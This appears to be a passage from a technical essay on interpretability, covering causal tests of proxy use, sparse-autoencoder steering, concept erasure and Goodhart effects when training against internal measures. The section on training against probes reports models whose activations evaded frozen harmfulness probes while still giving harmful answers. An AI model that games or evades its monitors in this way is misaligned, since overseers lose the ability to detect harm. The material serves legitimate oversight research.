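When the goal and both copies of the proxy start at +1, flipping one copy in the first policy lowers the score by 1.8 and flipping both lowers it by 3.6, so the separate effects add up to the joint one. In the second policy, flipping either copy alone doesn't change the score, but flipping both still lowers it by 3.6. An investigator who tested one feature at a time would find no evidence that the second policy uses the proxy, even though it relies on the proxy almost completely. The backup attention heads and the coding model's task-reading heads, both described earlier, are real examples of such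 redundancy.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report a similar effect for SAE features. They picked three features of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B associated with philosophical or introspective answers. Subtracting any one alone left answers to practical questions intact. Subtracting all three at the same strength turned recipes and tyre-changing instructions into sentence skeletons filled with placeholder words.

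The joint push was about 1.9 times as large as each single push, so some extra damage was likely. To control for this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also pushed in random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers after the joint push and in 6 of 2,400 after the random ones, so the directions mattered as well as the size. But the researchers subtracted a fixed amount whether or not the features were active, and they had chosen the features for being more active in introspective answers than in recipes. The joint push may have put the network into an abnormal state more than it removed something the network was using, so the backup heads are better evidence of redundancy.

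Steering has the opposite problem, because it shows how later layers would respond to a signal but not whether they normally receive it. Bal's inert matches show this most clearly. In five opposite-facing pairs, ablating the SAE feature had exactly zero effect on one member. Steering the same feature moved that member's output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs on average. The maze edit that sent the mouse to a place with no cheese has the same limit, which is why the substitution experiments mattered.

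The strength of an intervention can even reverse its result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled a feature "AI self-disclaimer" based on the text that activated it. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

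Damage from an intervention can also be mistaken for an effect. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, found no problems in some steered outputs whose variety of vocabulary had fallen to a third of normal. Even random pushes reduced variety by a third, so a random direction shows how much damage a push of that size does, but it can't replace the unaltered model as a baseline.

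### Effects that vary with context

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a feature has the same effect in every context. They removed features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always did the same thing, these changes would point in the same direction. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, the changes did so for 5 of 7,715 in one sparse autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third.

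The features still mattered. Hoang and colleagues ablated nine features together in a task where the model had to give the label that the prompt attached to certain words. Accuracy fell to 18.4% on examples the model had previously answered correctly. Ablating random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A feature that helps the model copy a word has the same function in every prompt, but it must raise the logit for "apple" in one and "car" in another. Similarly, a feature for "go towards the wall" would favour different moves on different CoinRun screens, so the experimenter would see a more consistent effect by measuring how much it favours moving towards the wall than by measuring how much it favours any one move.

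A feature's effect on the one output the experimenter chose can be steady while its effects on thousands of other logits vary, so the result is less damaging to causal weights than it first appears. But it undermines predictions of a feature's effect in a new situation that are based on its effect in a few familiar ones.

### What would justify the claim

No single test is enough to show that a policy acts on its proxy, but a combination of tests can be. The X-ray classifier discussed earlier, for example, may only be telling a "pneumonia" hospital from a "healthy" one.

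The investigator can start by training a probe on images where hospital and illness are not linked, such as X-rays of broken ribs from both hospitals. The probe should do far better on the real labels than on random ones. It can help find and label candidate features, but it shouldn't be the only way to choose them, because the counting network's middle layers had effects that its probes would not have predicted.

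Patching should provide the main evidence because the replacement values come from real images. The investigator copies the values of the hospital features from a broken-rib image taken at the "healthy" hospital into the classifier's run on a pneumonia case. If the classifier relies on the hospital, its pneumonia score should fall. Copying from the "pneumonia" hospital into a run on a healthy case should raise the score. Copying between images from the same hospital should have little effect on the score, as with copying between mazes that have cheese in the same place.

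The investigator then ablates all the hospital features together, in case some are copies of others, and compares the result with that of ablating random groups of features matched for number, activity and the size of the change. Finally, the investigator steers the features. The effect should grow steadily with steering strength within the features' natural range, and an effect that appears only beyond that range is weak evidence.

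| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | The information is present at this point | The policy may ignore it, or use information that the probe misses |
| Patching from matched inputs | Real values of the feature change the decision | The inputs may differ in other ways, or the combination of values may activate an unused pathway |
| Ablation of a whole group | The decision depends on the group | Copies outside the group may compensate, or general damage may look like dependence |
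| Steering within the natural range | Later layers respond to the feature | The policy may never use the feature this way |
| Matched random groups | The effect is specific to these features | Random changes also do damage, so they are not a neutral baseline |

The investigator should choose features on one set of images and measure their effects on another. When Tiwari and colleagues did this, features high in both rankings still changed more answers than features aligned only with the probe, though only modestly more (12.2% versus 8.5%). The tests should also cover varied contexts, and Grant and colleagues' check for newly active units is worth adding where the network's design allows it.

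The investigator also needs to patch and ablate the features that represent the illness, because a classifier can use the hospital a little and still decide mainly on the lungs. Investigators can justifiably claim that it acts on the proxy if changing the hospital features reverses decisions that conflict with the illness features, and does so clearly more often than the controls do. A few X-rays of healthy patients from the "pneumonia" hospital would be an even stronger test, if the investigator can get them.

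A claim that a policy does *not* act on its proxy is harder to justify. The investigator has to assume that the dictionary contains the proxy, that the ablated group includes every copy of it, and that the tests cover the situations in which the policy would use it. The narrow dictionaries, backup heads and mazes described earlier show that each of these assumptions can fail.

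## What can be separated when goal and proxy are entangled

Most of those tests change the proxy without changing the goal, or the reverse. Goal and proxy are *entangled* when an investigator can do this only in part or not at all. They may coincide throughout the data, they may share a direction in the network's activations, or the network may compute one from the other. The X-ray classifier could have all three problems if every sick patient came from one hospital, the network stored hospital and illness in overlapping directions, and it partly inferred the illness from the hospital.

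### When goal and proxy always coincide in the data

In the two-feature policy, the goal and proxy always agreed, so the policy's behavior depended only on the sum of their weights. Reversing the proxy's activation made it possible to recover each weight. This works only if the network has a separate activation for each feature, and training on ambiguous data puts little pressure on it to learn both, because once one cue predicts every answer, a second cannot improve accuracy.

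A small linear example shows how one cue can crowd out the other. Let the score be

$$s=w_g\,g+w_p\,(3p),$$

where the proxy arrives as a signal three times as strong as the goal. The correct answer always equals both $g$ and $p$, and gradient descent reduces the squared error, starting from weights of zero. Every step then raises $w_p$ three times as much as $w_g$, and training ends with $w_g=0.1$ and $w_p=0.3$. The goal contributes 0.1 to the score and the proxy contributes 0.9. By then the error is zero, so more training on the same data changes nothing.

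The example assumes that a goal feature already exists. A network that starts from pixels has to construct one, and if it learns the proxy first, the training error may fall to zero before the goal feature forms. No intervention could then recover the goal, because the network does not represent it.

Limited room makes this more likely. Bal trained his toy network to store 32 features of differing importance in eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the ten least important almost completely, rather than storing all 32 poorly. This shows that a network short of room may drop a feature outright, but it doesn't test whether redundancy is enough to make it do so, because the features occurred independently of each other.

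The biographies classifier did not have this problem because its language model had already learned about gender and professions from general text. An agent trained from scratch on ambiguous levels has no such earlier training, so a causal test that worked on the classifier may be able to separate much less in the agent.

Coincidence in the data also makes it hard to tell whether a network represents the proxy at all. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study this as a privacy problem: how much do the activations for a medical image reveal about a patient beyond the diagnosis? Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess whatever usually accompanies it. In this section's terms, let $\pi_1$ be the share of cases with a positive proxy in which the goal is positive too, and let $\pi_0$ be the same share among cases with a negative proxy. Ranking cases by the goal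 alone then identifies the proxy with a score of

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|\pi_1-\pi_0|,$$

where 0.5 is chance. When goal and proxy agree in 98 of 100 cases, the difference is $0.98-0.02=0.96$ and the score is 0.98. A probe could therefore detect the proxy almost perfectly in a network that represents only the goal. Better evidence comes from cases with the same goal value and different proxy values, which He and colleagues use to measure what they call conditional leakage. Only two cases in 100 can supply that contrast here, and with complete agreement there are none.

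### When goal and proxy share a direction

Now suppose the network does represent both, in directions $u_g$ and $u_p$ of length one. Their cosine $c$ is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. The activation is

$$h=g\,u_g+p\,u_p.$$

A policy that reads exactly the proxy direction computes

$$u_p\cdot h=p+c\,g,$$

so it responds to the goal with weight $c$, even though its readout points straight at the proxy. On a disagreement case with $g=+1$ and $p=-1$, the result is −0.4 at $c=0.6$ and −0.05 at $c=0.95$. The policy follows the proxy both times, but at $c=0.95$ a small disturbance could reverse the decision.

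Projecting out the proxy's direction removes part of the goal along with the proxy. The remaining part of the goal is $g\,(u_g-c\,u_p)$, which has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ for a goal of strength 1.

| Cosine $c$ | Response to the goal when a policy reads the proxy direction | Length of the goal direction left after projection | Response to the goal when a policy reads the goal direction, after projection |
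|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that ablating the proxy direction can overstate how much a policy relies on the proxy. On an ordinary training case with $g=p=+1$, a policy whose readout is exactly the goal direction scores $1+c$ before the projection and $1-c^2$ after it, so it loses a fraction $c$ of its score. At $c=0.95$, the ablation removes 95% of this policy's score.

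A more careful edit avoids this if the investigator knows both directions. The vector

$$r=\frac{u_p-c\,u_g}{1-c^2}$$

reads off the proxy alone, since $r\cdot h=p$. Subtracting $p\,u_p$ then leaves the goal untouched. The price is sensitivity to error. The length of $r$ is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so it can magnify unrelated activity by a factor of 1.25 at $c=0.6$ and 3.2 at $c=0.95$.

At $c=1$ the formula divides by zero, and for good reason. The activation is $(g+p)\,u$, which is the same for a goal of 1 with no proxy as for a proxy of 1 with no goal. No edit at that layer can treat the two situations differently. (At $c=-1$, as in Bal's pairs of features on opposite ends of one line, the sign still shows which feature is present, provided they rarely occur together. A goal and proxy that always coincided would cancel out.)

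Overlap also causes side effects when a feature is steered. Duan (2026) explains in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* that a small push along one feature's direction changes every later feature that is sensitive to that direction. Duan measured the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four language models and tried to predict them from statistics collected beforehand. The best predictor in GPT-2-small was how closely other features crowded around the steered feature's direction, but other statistics predicted best in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The angle between a goal and a proxy is therefore a reason to expect interference, but a poor guide to its size in a real network.

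### What concept erasure does to a correlated goal

*Concept erasure* means editing activations so that a probe can no longer predict a concept from them. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. It also gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes these averages equal.

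When the data are correlated, this edit can damage the goal even if $u_g$ and $u_p$ are at right angles. Take the two-feature data again, with 98% agreement and so a correlation of 0.96. Cases with a positive proxy differ on average from cases with a negative one along $u_p+0.96\,u_g$, because the goal usually comes along too. Working the LEACE formula through for these two features leaves nothing in the proxy direction, and in the goal direction it leaves

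$$g-0.96\,p.$$

That is $0.04g$ when goal and proxy agree and $1.96g$ when they disagree. Its correlation with the goal is $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$, the same formula as for overlapping directions, with the correlation in place of the cosine. Its sign always matches the goal's, but in 98 of 100 cases it is so small that modest noise would hide it.

The remaining value also still contains information about the proxy. When $g=+1$, it is 0.04 if the proxy is positive and 1.96 if the proxy is negative, so anyone who knows the goal can determine the proxy exactly from this value.

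He and colleagues prove that some such failure is unavoidable, and the reason is short. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average edited activations for positive and negative goals, and suppose the proxy makes no difference to these averages once the goal is known. The average for positive-proxy cases minus the average for negative-proxy cases is then

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

Erasing the proxy from the whole dataset requires $(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$ to be zero. If goal and proxy are correlated, $\pi_1-\pi_0$ is not zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and no linear classifier can recover the goal. An eraser that works on the whole dataset must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the goal or leave traces of the proxy among cases with the same goal.

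The alternative from He et al. removes only the differences that the proxy makes among cases with the same goal value. In the two-feature example, those differences lie entirely along $u_p$, so the goal survives and the proxy can be predicted only from the goal. They tested the method on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the chest tube that doctors often insert to treat it. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the task performance lost with LEACE, while keeping the tube's detectability among these patients within a preset margin of LEACE's. It needs labels for both the goal and the proxy, and some patients in whom the two disagree.

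When the correlation is weaker, erasure can do little damage. When *LEACE* erased gender from a language model's representations of biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A proof by He and colleagues suggests why, since the gap compares men and women within one profession, where the activations can still carry gender after erasure.

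Erasure can also serve as a causal test, but the choice of eraser can change the result. *LEACE* removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an earlier method that also prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept but doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. Erasing random directions made no difference. The SAL result alone would therefore overstate how much the model depends on parts of speech, and the LEACE figure may also include some damage to correlated information.

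In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) add a second requirement to LEACE's, that the edit must not change the covariance between the activations and the task label. The method needs task labels, and the directions associated with task and concept must not coincide. They report that it damages the main task less than earlier erasers did, including on the biographies.

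When the correlation is very strong, meeting the requirement can take activations far larger than any input produces. In the two-feature example, the edit has to stretch what LEACE would leave, so that the goal direction holds about $0.5g$ in the agreeing cases and $25g$ in the disagreeing ones. Half of the preserved covariance then comes from the disagreeing cases, which are only two in 100. Holstege and colleagues also prove that the refinement makes no difference if a linear output layer is retrained afterwards without penalising large weights. It helps when the network's later layers stay fixed, as they do when an investigator tests a finished policy.

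### Why sparse autoencoders blend correlated features

Unlike erasure, an SAE doesn't need anyone to name and label the concept, but a theorem limits what any method without labels can achieve. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) considers data that arise from several independent factors, such as an object's shape and position. A representation is *disentangled*, roughly, if changing one factor changes only one part of it. The paper proves that infinitely many other sets of factors would be just as independent and produce exactly the same data, even though each new factor depends on all the original ones.

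Two independent factors with bell-curve distributions of equal spread show how this can be. If $g$ and $p$ are the factors, then

$$\frac{g+p}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{g-p}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and have the same distributions. Nothing in the data favours the first pair over the second. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with unlimited data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way of picking out the good models without labels.

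The theorem doesn't rule out SAEs, because it allows assumptions about the data and the model. SAEs rely on the assumption that few features are active at once. Suppose the goal and proxy directions are at right angles, and the goal is active alone at strength 1. A dictionary with the true directions represents this with a total activation of 1. A dictionary with mixed directions needs 0.71 of each, or 1.41 in total, so the sparsity penalty favours the true directions. But if goal and proxy are always active together at strength 1, two separate features total 2 and a single blended feature needs only 1.41, so the penalty favours the blend.

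Blending can also occur when features do appear apart, if the dictionary is too narrow to hold them all. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the problem its name and trace it to the part of the training objective that rewards accurate reconstruction. They reduce it to an SAE with one feature to learn and data with two, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at right angles. In one version, $f_1$ appears alone in 30% of cases, both appear in 10%, and neither appears in the rest. If the SAE's direction is at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, the expected squared error is

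$$E(\theta)=0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

Learning $f_1$ exactly gives an error of 0.100. The minimum is 0.070, at an angle of about 17° from $f_1$. Tilting the direction slightly adds a little error in the common cases, but it recovers part of $f_2$ in the cases where the SAE would otherwise miss it completely, and squared error gives the most weight to large misses. If $f_1$ appears alone in 10% of cases and with $f_2$ in 30%, the best angle is about 40°, close to an even blend. In both versions, the loss curves plotted by Chanin and colleagues are lowest between the two features, and adding a sparsity penalty doesn't move that minimum.

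A blended feature distorts causal weights. When both features are present in an input, ablating the 17° direction removes slightly more than all of $f_1$ and 36% of $f_2$. An investigator who had labelled the direction "$f_1$" would therefore attribute effects of $f_2$ to $f_1$.

When it could learn two features, the SAE recovered both true directions, whether $f_1$ and $f_2$ were positively or negatively correlated. Those two directions can reconstruct every case, so tilting one to cover for a missing feature no longer reduces the error. This is encouraging, but the correlation was weak. In the positive version, $f_2$ appeared in 20% of the cases with $f_1$ and 10% of those without, giving a correlation of about 0.13, compared with 0.96 in the two-feature policy. If the features always appear together, a single equal blend of them reconstructs everything, leaving no error for a second feature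 to reduce.

Making an SAE wider can cause a different fault, called *absorption*. If a specific feature appears only when a general one does, a wide SAE may turn the general feature off whenever the specific one is active. A proxy that seems absent on some inputs might then still be represented there as part of a more specific feature.

To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, trained it further, and measured how much the old features' directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what would be expected by chance. Hedging fell steeply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached zero. It is less clear how much hedging matters for removing a proxy. They also trained nested SAEs, whose small inner dictionaries must reconstruct the activations on their own. Putting more weight on the inner dictionaries should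 increase hedging, but it improved the score based on SHIFT, and they say they don't fully understand why.

### When the network computes the proxy from the goal

Goal and proxy may have separate directions and still be hard to vary independently, because changing one changes the other further on. Let the network compute

$$p=0.9\,g+n,\qquad a=0.1\,g+1.0\,p,$$

where $n$ is noise unrelated to the goal and $a$ is the score for an action. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $a=1.0\,g+n$. The goal's *total effect*, meaning the change in the score when the goal rises by 1 and everything downstream responds, is therefore 1.0. Its *direct effect*, which bypasses the proxy, is 0.1. The table starts from $g=1$ and $n=0$.

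| Intervention | Goal | Proxy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Raise the goal by 1 and let the proxy respond | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Raise the goal by 1 and hold the proxy fixed | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Raise the proxy by 1 and leave the goal alone | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Testing one feature at a time gives the goal and the proxy the same causal weight, 1.0, which suggests that the policy depends on both equally. Holding the proxy fixed while changing the goal corrects this. The investigator runs the network once and saves the proxy's activation, then runs it again with the goal's activation changed and the saved proxy value restored before later layers can use the new one. The score rises by only 0.1. If unfamiliar conditions push the proxy to +1 while the goal is −1, the score is 0.9, so the policy follows the proxy.

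Statistics alone could in principle find the same weights by comparing cases in which noise happened to separate the proxy from the goal. If the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.1, the correlation between goal and proxy is about 0.99, so the estimate would rest on very small differences. An intervention can make the difference as large as the investigator likes, but it may create a state that no input produces. It also has to hold every copy of the proxy fixed. Otherwise, part of the goal's effect will pass through the missed copies and be counted as direct.

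A small direct effect does not prove a fault. A well-trained CoinRun agent might locate the coin, compute the direction to it, and then move. Holding the computed direction fixed would remove nearly all of the coin's effect, even though the agent is doing what its designers wanted. The investigator therefore has to know what the intermediate feature represents. That may not be possible for a pair like "true" and "true according to smart humans", or for mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart.

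The results of these tests also depend on the order of computation. The X-ray classifier might estimate the illness mostly from the hospital, say as $0.9p+0.1e$, where $p$ is the hospital and $e$ is evidence from the lungs, and then decide on that estimate alone. Changing $p$ by 1 then has a total effect of 0.9 on the decision score. Its direct effect, measured with the illness estimate held fixed, is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the classifier doesn't use the hospital. An investigator who doesn't know the order of computation therefore needs to measure both effects.

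Real networks are also nonlinear. If the score were $g\times p$, raising the goal $g$ by 1 while holding the proxy $p$ fixed would change the score by $p$, so the goal would have no single direct effect. Measuring the effect at several natural values of the proxy would at least show how much it varies.

### Ways to pull them apart

A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as an X-ray with and without a hospital's corner marking. The difference between their activations gives the marking's direction without labels or a large dataset. In the two-feature data, one pair that differs only in the proxy gives $u_p$, whereas the difference between the average activations for positive and negative proxies gives $u_p+0.96\,u_g$, an almost even blend of the two directions, however many cases are averaged. Such pairs are a form of supervision, so the disentanglement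 theorem doesn't rule this out.

Making a proxy pair requires changing the proxy and nothing else. It does not require knowing the correct output, so a pair is easier to make than a labelled disagreement case. In CoinRun there is hardly any difference, because moving the coin away from the wall produces both a pair and a labelled case. If a goal pair and a proxy pair give the same direction at some layer, that layer does not separate the goal from the proxy.

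The next step is to look at an earlier layer, before the goal and proxy combine. A later layer helps only if a copy of the information bypassed the point where they combine. In the maze network, the cheese had its own channels halfway through, but cheese and corner seemed to share channels near the output. When several layers are edited, each edit changes what the later layers receive, so *LEACE* fits its erasers one at a time, from the first layer to the last, on activations that the earlier edits have already changed.

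Wider dictionaries require data in which goal and proxy sometimes occur apart, as the toy SAEs show. They can be checked with a test from Karvonen and colleagues, who train a probe for each of several related classes, ablate the SAE features that matter most to one probe, and measure how far that probe's accuracy falls compared with the others'. Duan compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features on the same Llama model. Steering with the wider dictionary still had side effects that Duan could predict, but choosing features by those predictions was less reliable than with the smaller one.

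If the network never learned a goal feature, no choice of pairs, layers or dictionaries will find one. The designers then need training data in which following the proxy sometimes fails.

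## Whether the separation survives optimization

Once an investigator has separated a goal feature from a proxy feature, a developer might use the result to discard candidate policies that rely on the proxy, or to penalize the proxy's activation during training. Either step favours policies that score well on the internal measurement, whether or not they have the property it was meant to detect, so the measurement can itself become a proxy.

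The risk is lowest in diagnosis, where nobody changes the policy in response to the measurement. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes an SAE for this purpose. The SAE separates the robot's activations for the instruction, the camera image and the coming action, so a feature's position is part of its meaning. A feature that turns on at the action positions just before the gripper closes on a black bowl can be labelled as tracking that closure. Many features kept one meaning on episodes outside the SAE's training data.

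A *single edit* changes the network once, as when SHIFT zeroed 55 features. The network can't adapt to the edit unless someone trains it further, but even retraining the output layer can bring part of the proxy back. In *repeated optimization*, the measurement influences every training step. *SAEPO* (2026) trains an SAE on a language model, then keeps the SAE fixed while reinforcement learning changes the model. Throughout this training, it uses the SAE's features to work out which words in an answer deserve credit.

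### How selection spoils a good measure

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the intended goal as

$$G=M+\xi,$$

where $M$ is the measure and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. It represents optimization as keeping only the cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. There is no Goodhart effect if the goal stays correlated with the measure and rises to its maximum. The effect is weak if the correlation disappears, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

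Which of these happens depends on how often the discrepancy is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak if the discrepancy follows a bell curve. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, pushing the measure higher eventually harms the goal.

A small example shows why ordinary data gives little warning that a measure will fail under strong selection. The goal follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measure equals the goal except in one case in 1,000, where something unrelated adds 10. The two correlate at 0.95. Among cases where the measure exceeds 2, the goal averages about 2.3, so mild selection works well. Among cases where it exceeds 5, nearly all are errors and the goal averages about 0, no better than choosing at random. An internal feature that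 is occasionally very active for the wrong reason could behave the same way.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar turning point in many small simulated environments. Agents trained on a proxy reward began to do worse on the true reward after a certain amount of optimization.

### A robot guided by its own features

A robot often learns only at the end of a task whether it succeeded, so a reward read from its internal features at every step would be useful. In 2026, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this idea on the robot policy Octo-Base in the SimplerEnv simulator. The SAE features looked promising because they tracked the task and its phases, responded selectively to actions in states the policy normally reaches, and correlated with success in a small pilot.

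The researchers did not change the policy's parameters. They used the features to choose among candidate sequences of movements. The chosen sequences had much higher SAE reward than random ones, but the robot did not succeed more often.

| How the robot chose its movements | Successes in four runs |
|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampler | 3 |
| Ranking by SAE features | 1 |
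| Ranking by random features | 1 |
| Random choice of sequence | 1 |

Four runs per method are too few for a firm conclusion. If the method made no difference, five successes in eight runs would still split four to one between the two methods, in either direction, one time in seven. The researchers' own sampler is a fairer baseline than the unmodified policy, and in that comparison chance would produce a gap of three to one or more about half the time.

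Ranking candidates by SAE features did no worse than choosing at random, so the results don't show that the features themselves did harm. Choosing among candidates by any method may have disrupted the robot's movements. The features may also have been poor predictors of success from the start, since the pilot was small. But the experiment does show that an internal reward can increase greatly without any visible improvement in the task.

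### Training against a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests repeated optimization more thoroughly. In one set of experiments, the researchers started with language models that comply with harmful requests. They trained probes to distinguish activations for harmful answers from activations for harmless ones, with a positive score $z$ meaning harmful. They then trained each model on its own answers to reduce

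$$\text{average of }\max(0,\,1+z)\;+\;\beta\times\text{drift}.$$

The first term pushes the score at each word below −1, and the second penalizes changes in how the model responds to ordinary requests.

When the probes stayed frozen, the first term fell to zero, but a standard harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The models' activations had moved to the harmless side of the probe, but the models still gave harmful answers. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, where someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal.

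A causal weight could become misleading in much the same way. If training penalized the proxy's original direction, the network could store the proxy in a different direction. An investigator who ablated the original direction would then find no effect, even though the policy still followed the proxy.

The results were much better when the researchers kept training the probes on the model's current activations. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the models kept at least 95% of their original scores on general tests. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's share of honest answers under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of them.

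After training the models on internal measurements, the researchers trained new probes from scratch. These detected dishonesty about as well as before, with scores of 0.98 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. For harmfulness, the scores were 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. These results are some evidence against a blanket rule that developers should never train on internal measurements, which some people support because they expect models to learn to evade the tools that inspect them. But a new probe shows only that the model still represents the property, and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimization.

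The harmfulness training also had odd side effects, because the probe penalized harmful answers without specifying what a good answer was. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and much of their output was disrupted text. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

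*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that new probes recovered high accuracy after training. It reports that toxicity stayed detectable after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on examples to imitate. This presumably refers to the original probes, since the new ones worked in both cases. Either way, a probe's reliability can depend on the training method as well as on what the probe measures.

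### Removing one bias and getting another

A single edit can go wrong when optimization follows it. Developers often train language models on scores from a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models often give long answers higher scores, so a developer may try to remove the effect of length on the score.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what such an edit does to a policy that then trains on the corrected score. They call a feature *spurious* if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. To estimate how much the reward model relies on each feature, they fit a weighted sum of the features to its scores on an *audit set* of responses. The standard correction subtracts the unwanted feature's contribution:

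$$\tilde R'(x,y)=\tilde R(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $\tilde R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\phi_i$ is the feature, and $g_i$ is its weight in the fitted sum. On the audit set, the correction reduces $g_i$ to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues then compare a policy optimized for the original score with one optimized for the corrected score. They classify the result by how the true reward and the other spurious features change.

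| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A version of their mathematical model with three features shows how one correction can have different results. Let $l$ be an answer's length, $k$ its expressed confidence and $q$ its accuracy. Only accuracy counts towards the true reward, but the reward model computes

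$$\tilde R=l+0.5k+q.$$

Across the starting policy's answers, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a penalty of strength 1, training shifts each feature's mean by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, each correlation multiplied by the rewarded feature's weight.

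Suppose longer answers are less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and more accurate (0.3), while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. Under the original score, average confidence is $-0.5+0.5=0$ and average accuracy is $0.3+1=1.3$. Removing length from the score reduces length by 1, as the developers intended, but it also raises confidence to 0.5 and lowers accuracy to 1.0, which is harmful bias substitution.

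The same correction has other results if the starting policy's answers have different correlations.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
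| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The corrected reward model gives length a causal weight of 0, confidence 0.5 and accuracy 1 in every row. It never comes to rely more on confidence. In the middle two rows, longer answers were less confident, so the old reward for length had kept confidence down, and the correction removed that reward. Correct causal weights for the reward model therefore don't show what a policy will do when it trains on the score.

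Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit set can tell these four results apart, even with access to the true reward. Like the table, their proof varies only the starting policy, which leaves the audit set unchanged. They also prove that measuring the features and the true reward on the optimized policies' answers is enough to tell the results apart. This second proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and it assumes that someone can measure the true reward and list the relevant spurious features. A clean result rules out substitution only among the features on that list.

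### Evidence of bias substitution

To test this in a real language model, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a standard reward model and penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. On TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The model's confidence also became less predictive of whether its answers were correct. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their levels before this training, so the penalty caused the change.

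This is good evidence that a length penalty can have harmful side effects, though the increase in confidence is small. The experiment doesn't show that the added confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have removed useful content from answers, which would be overcorrection as well as substitution.

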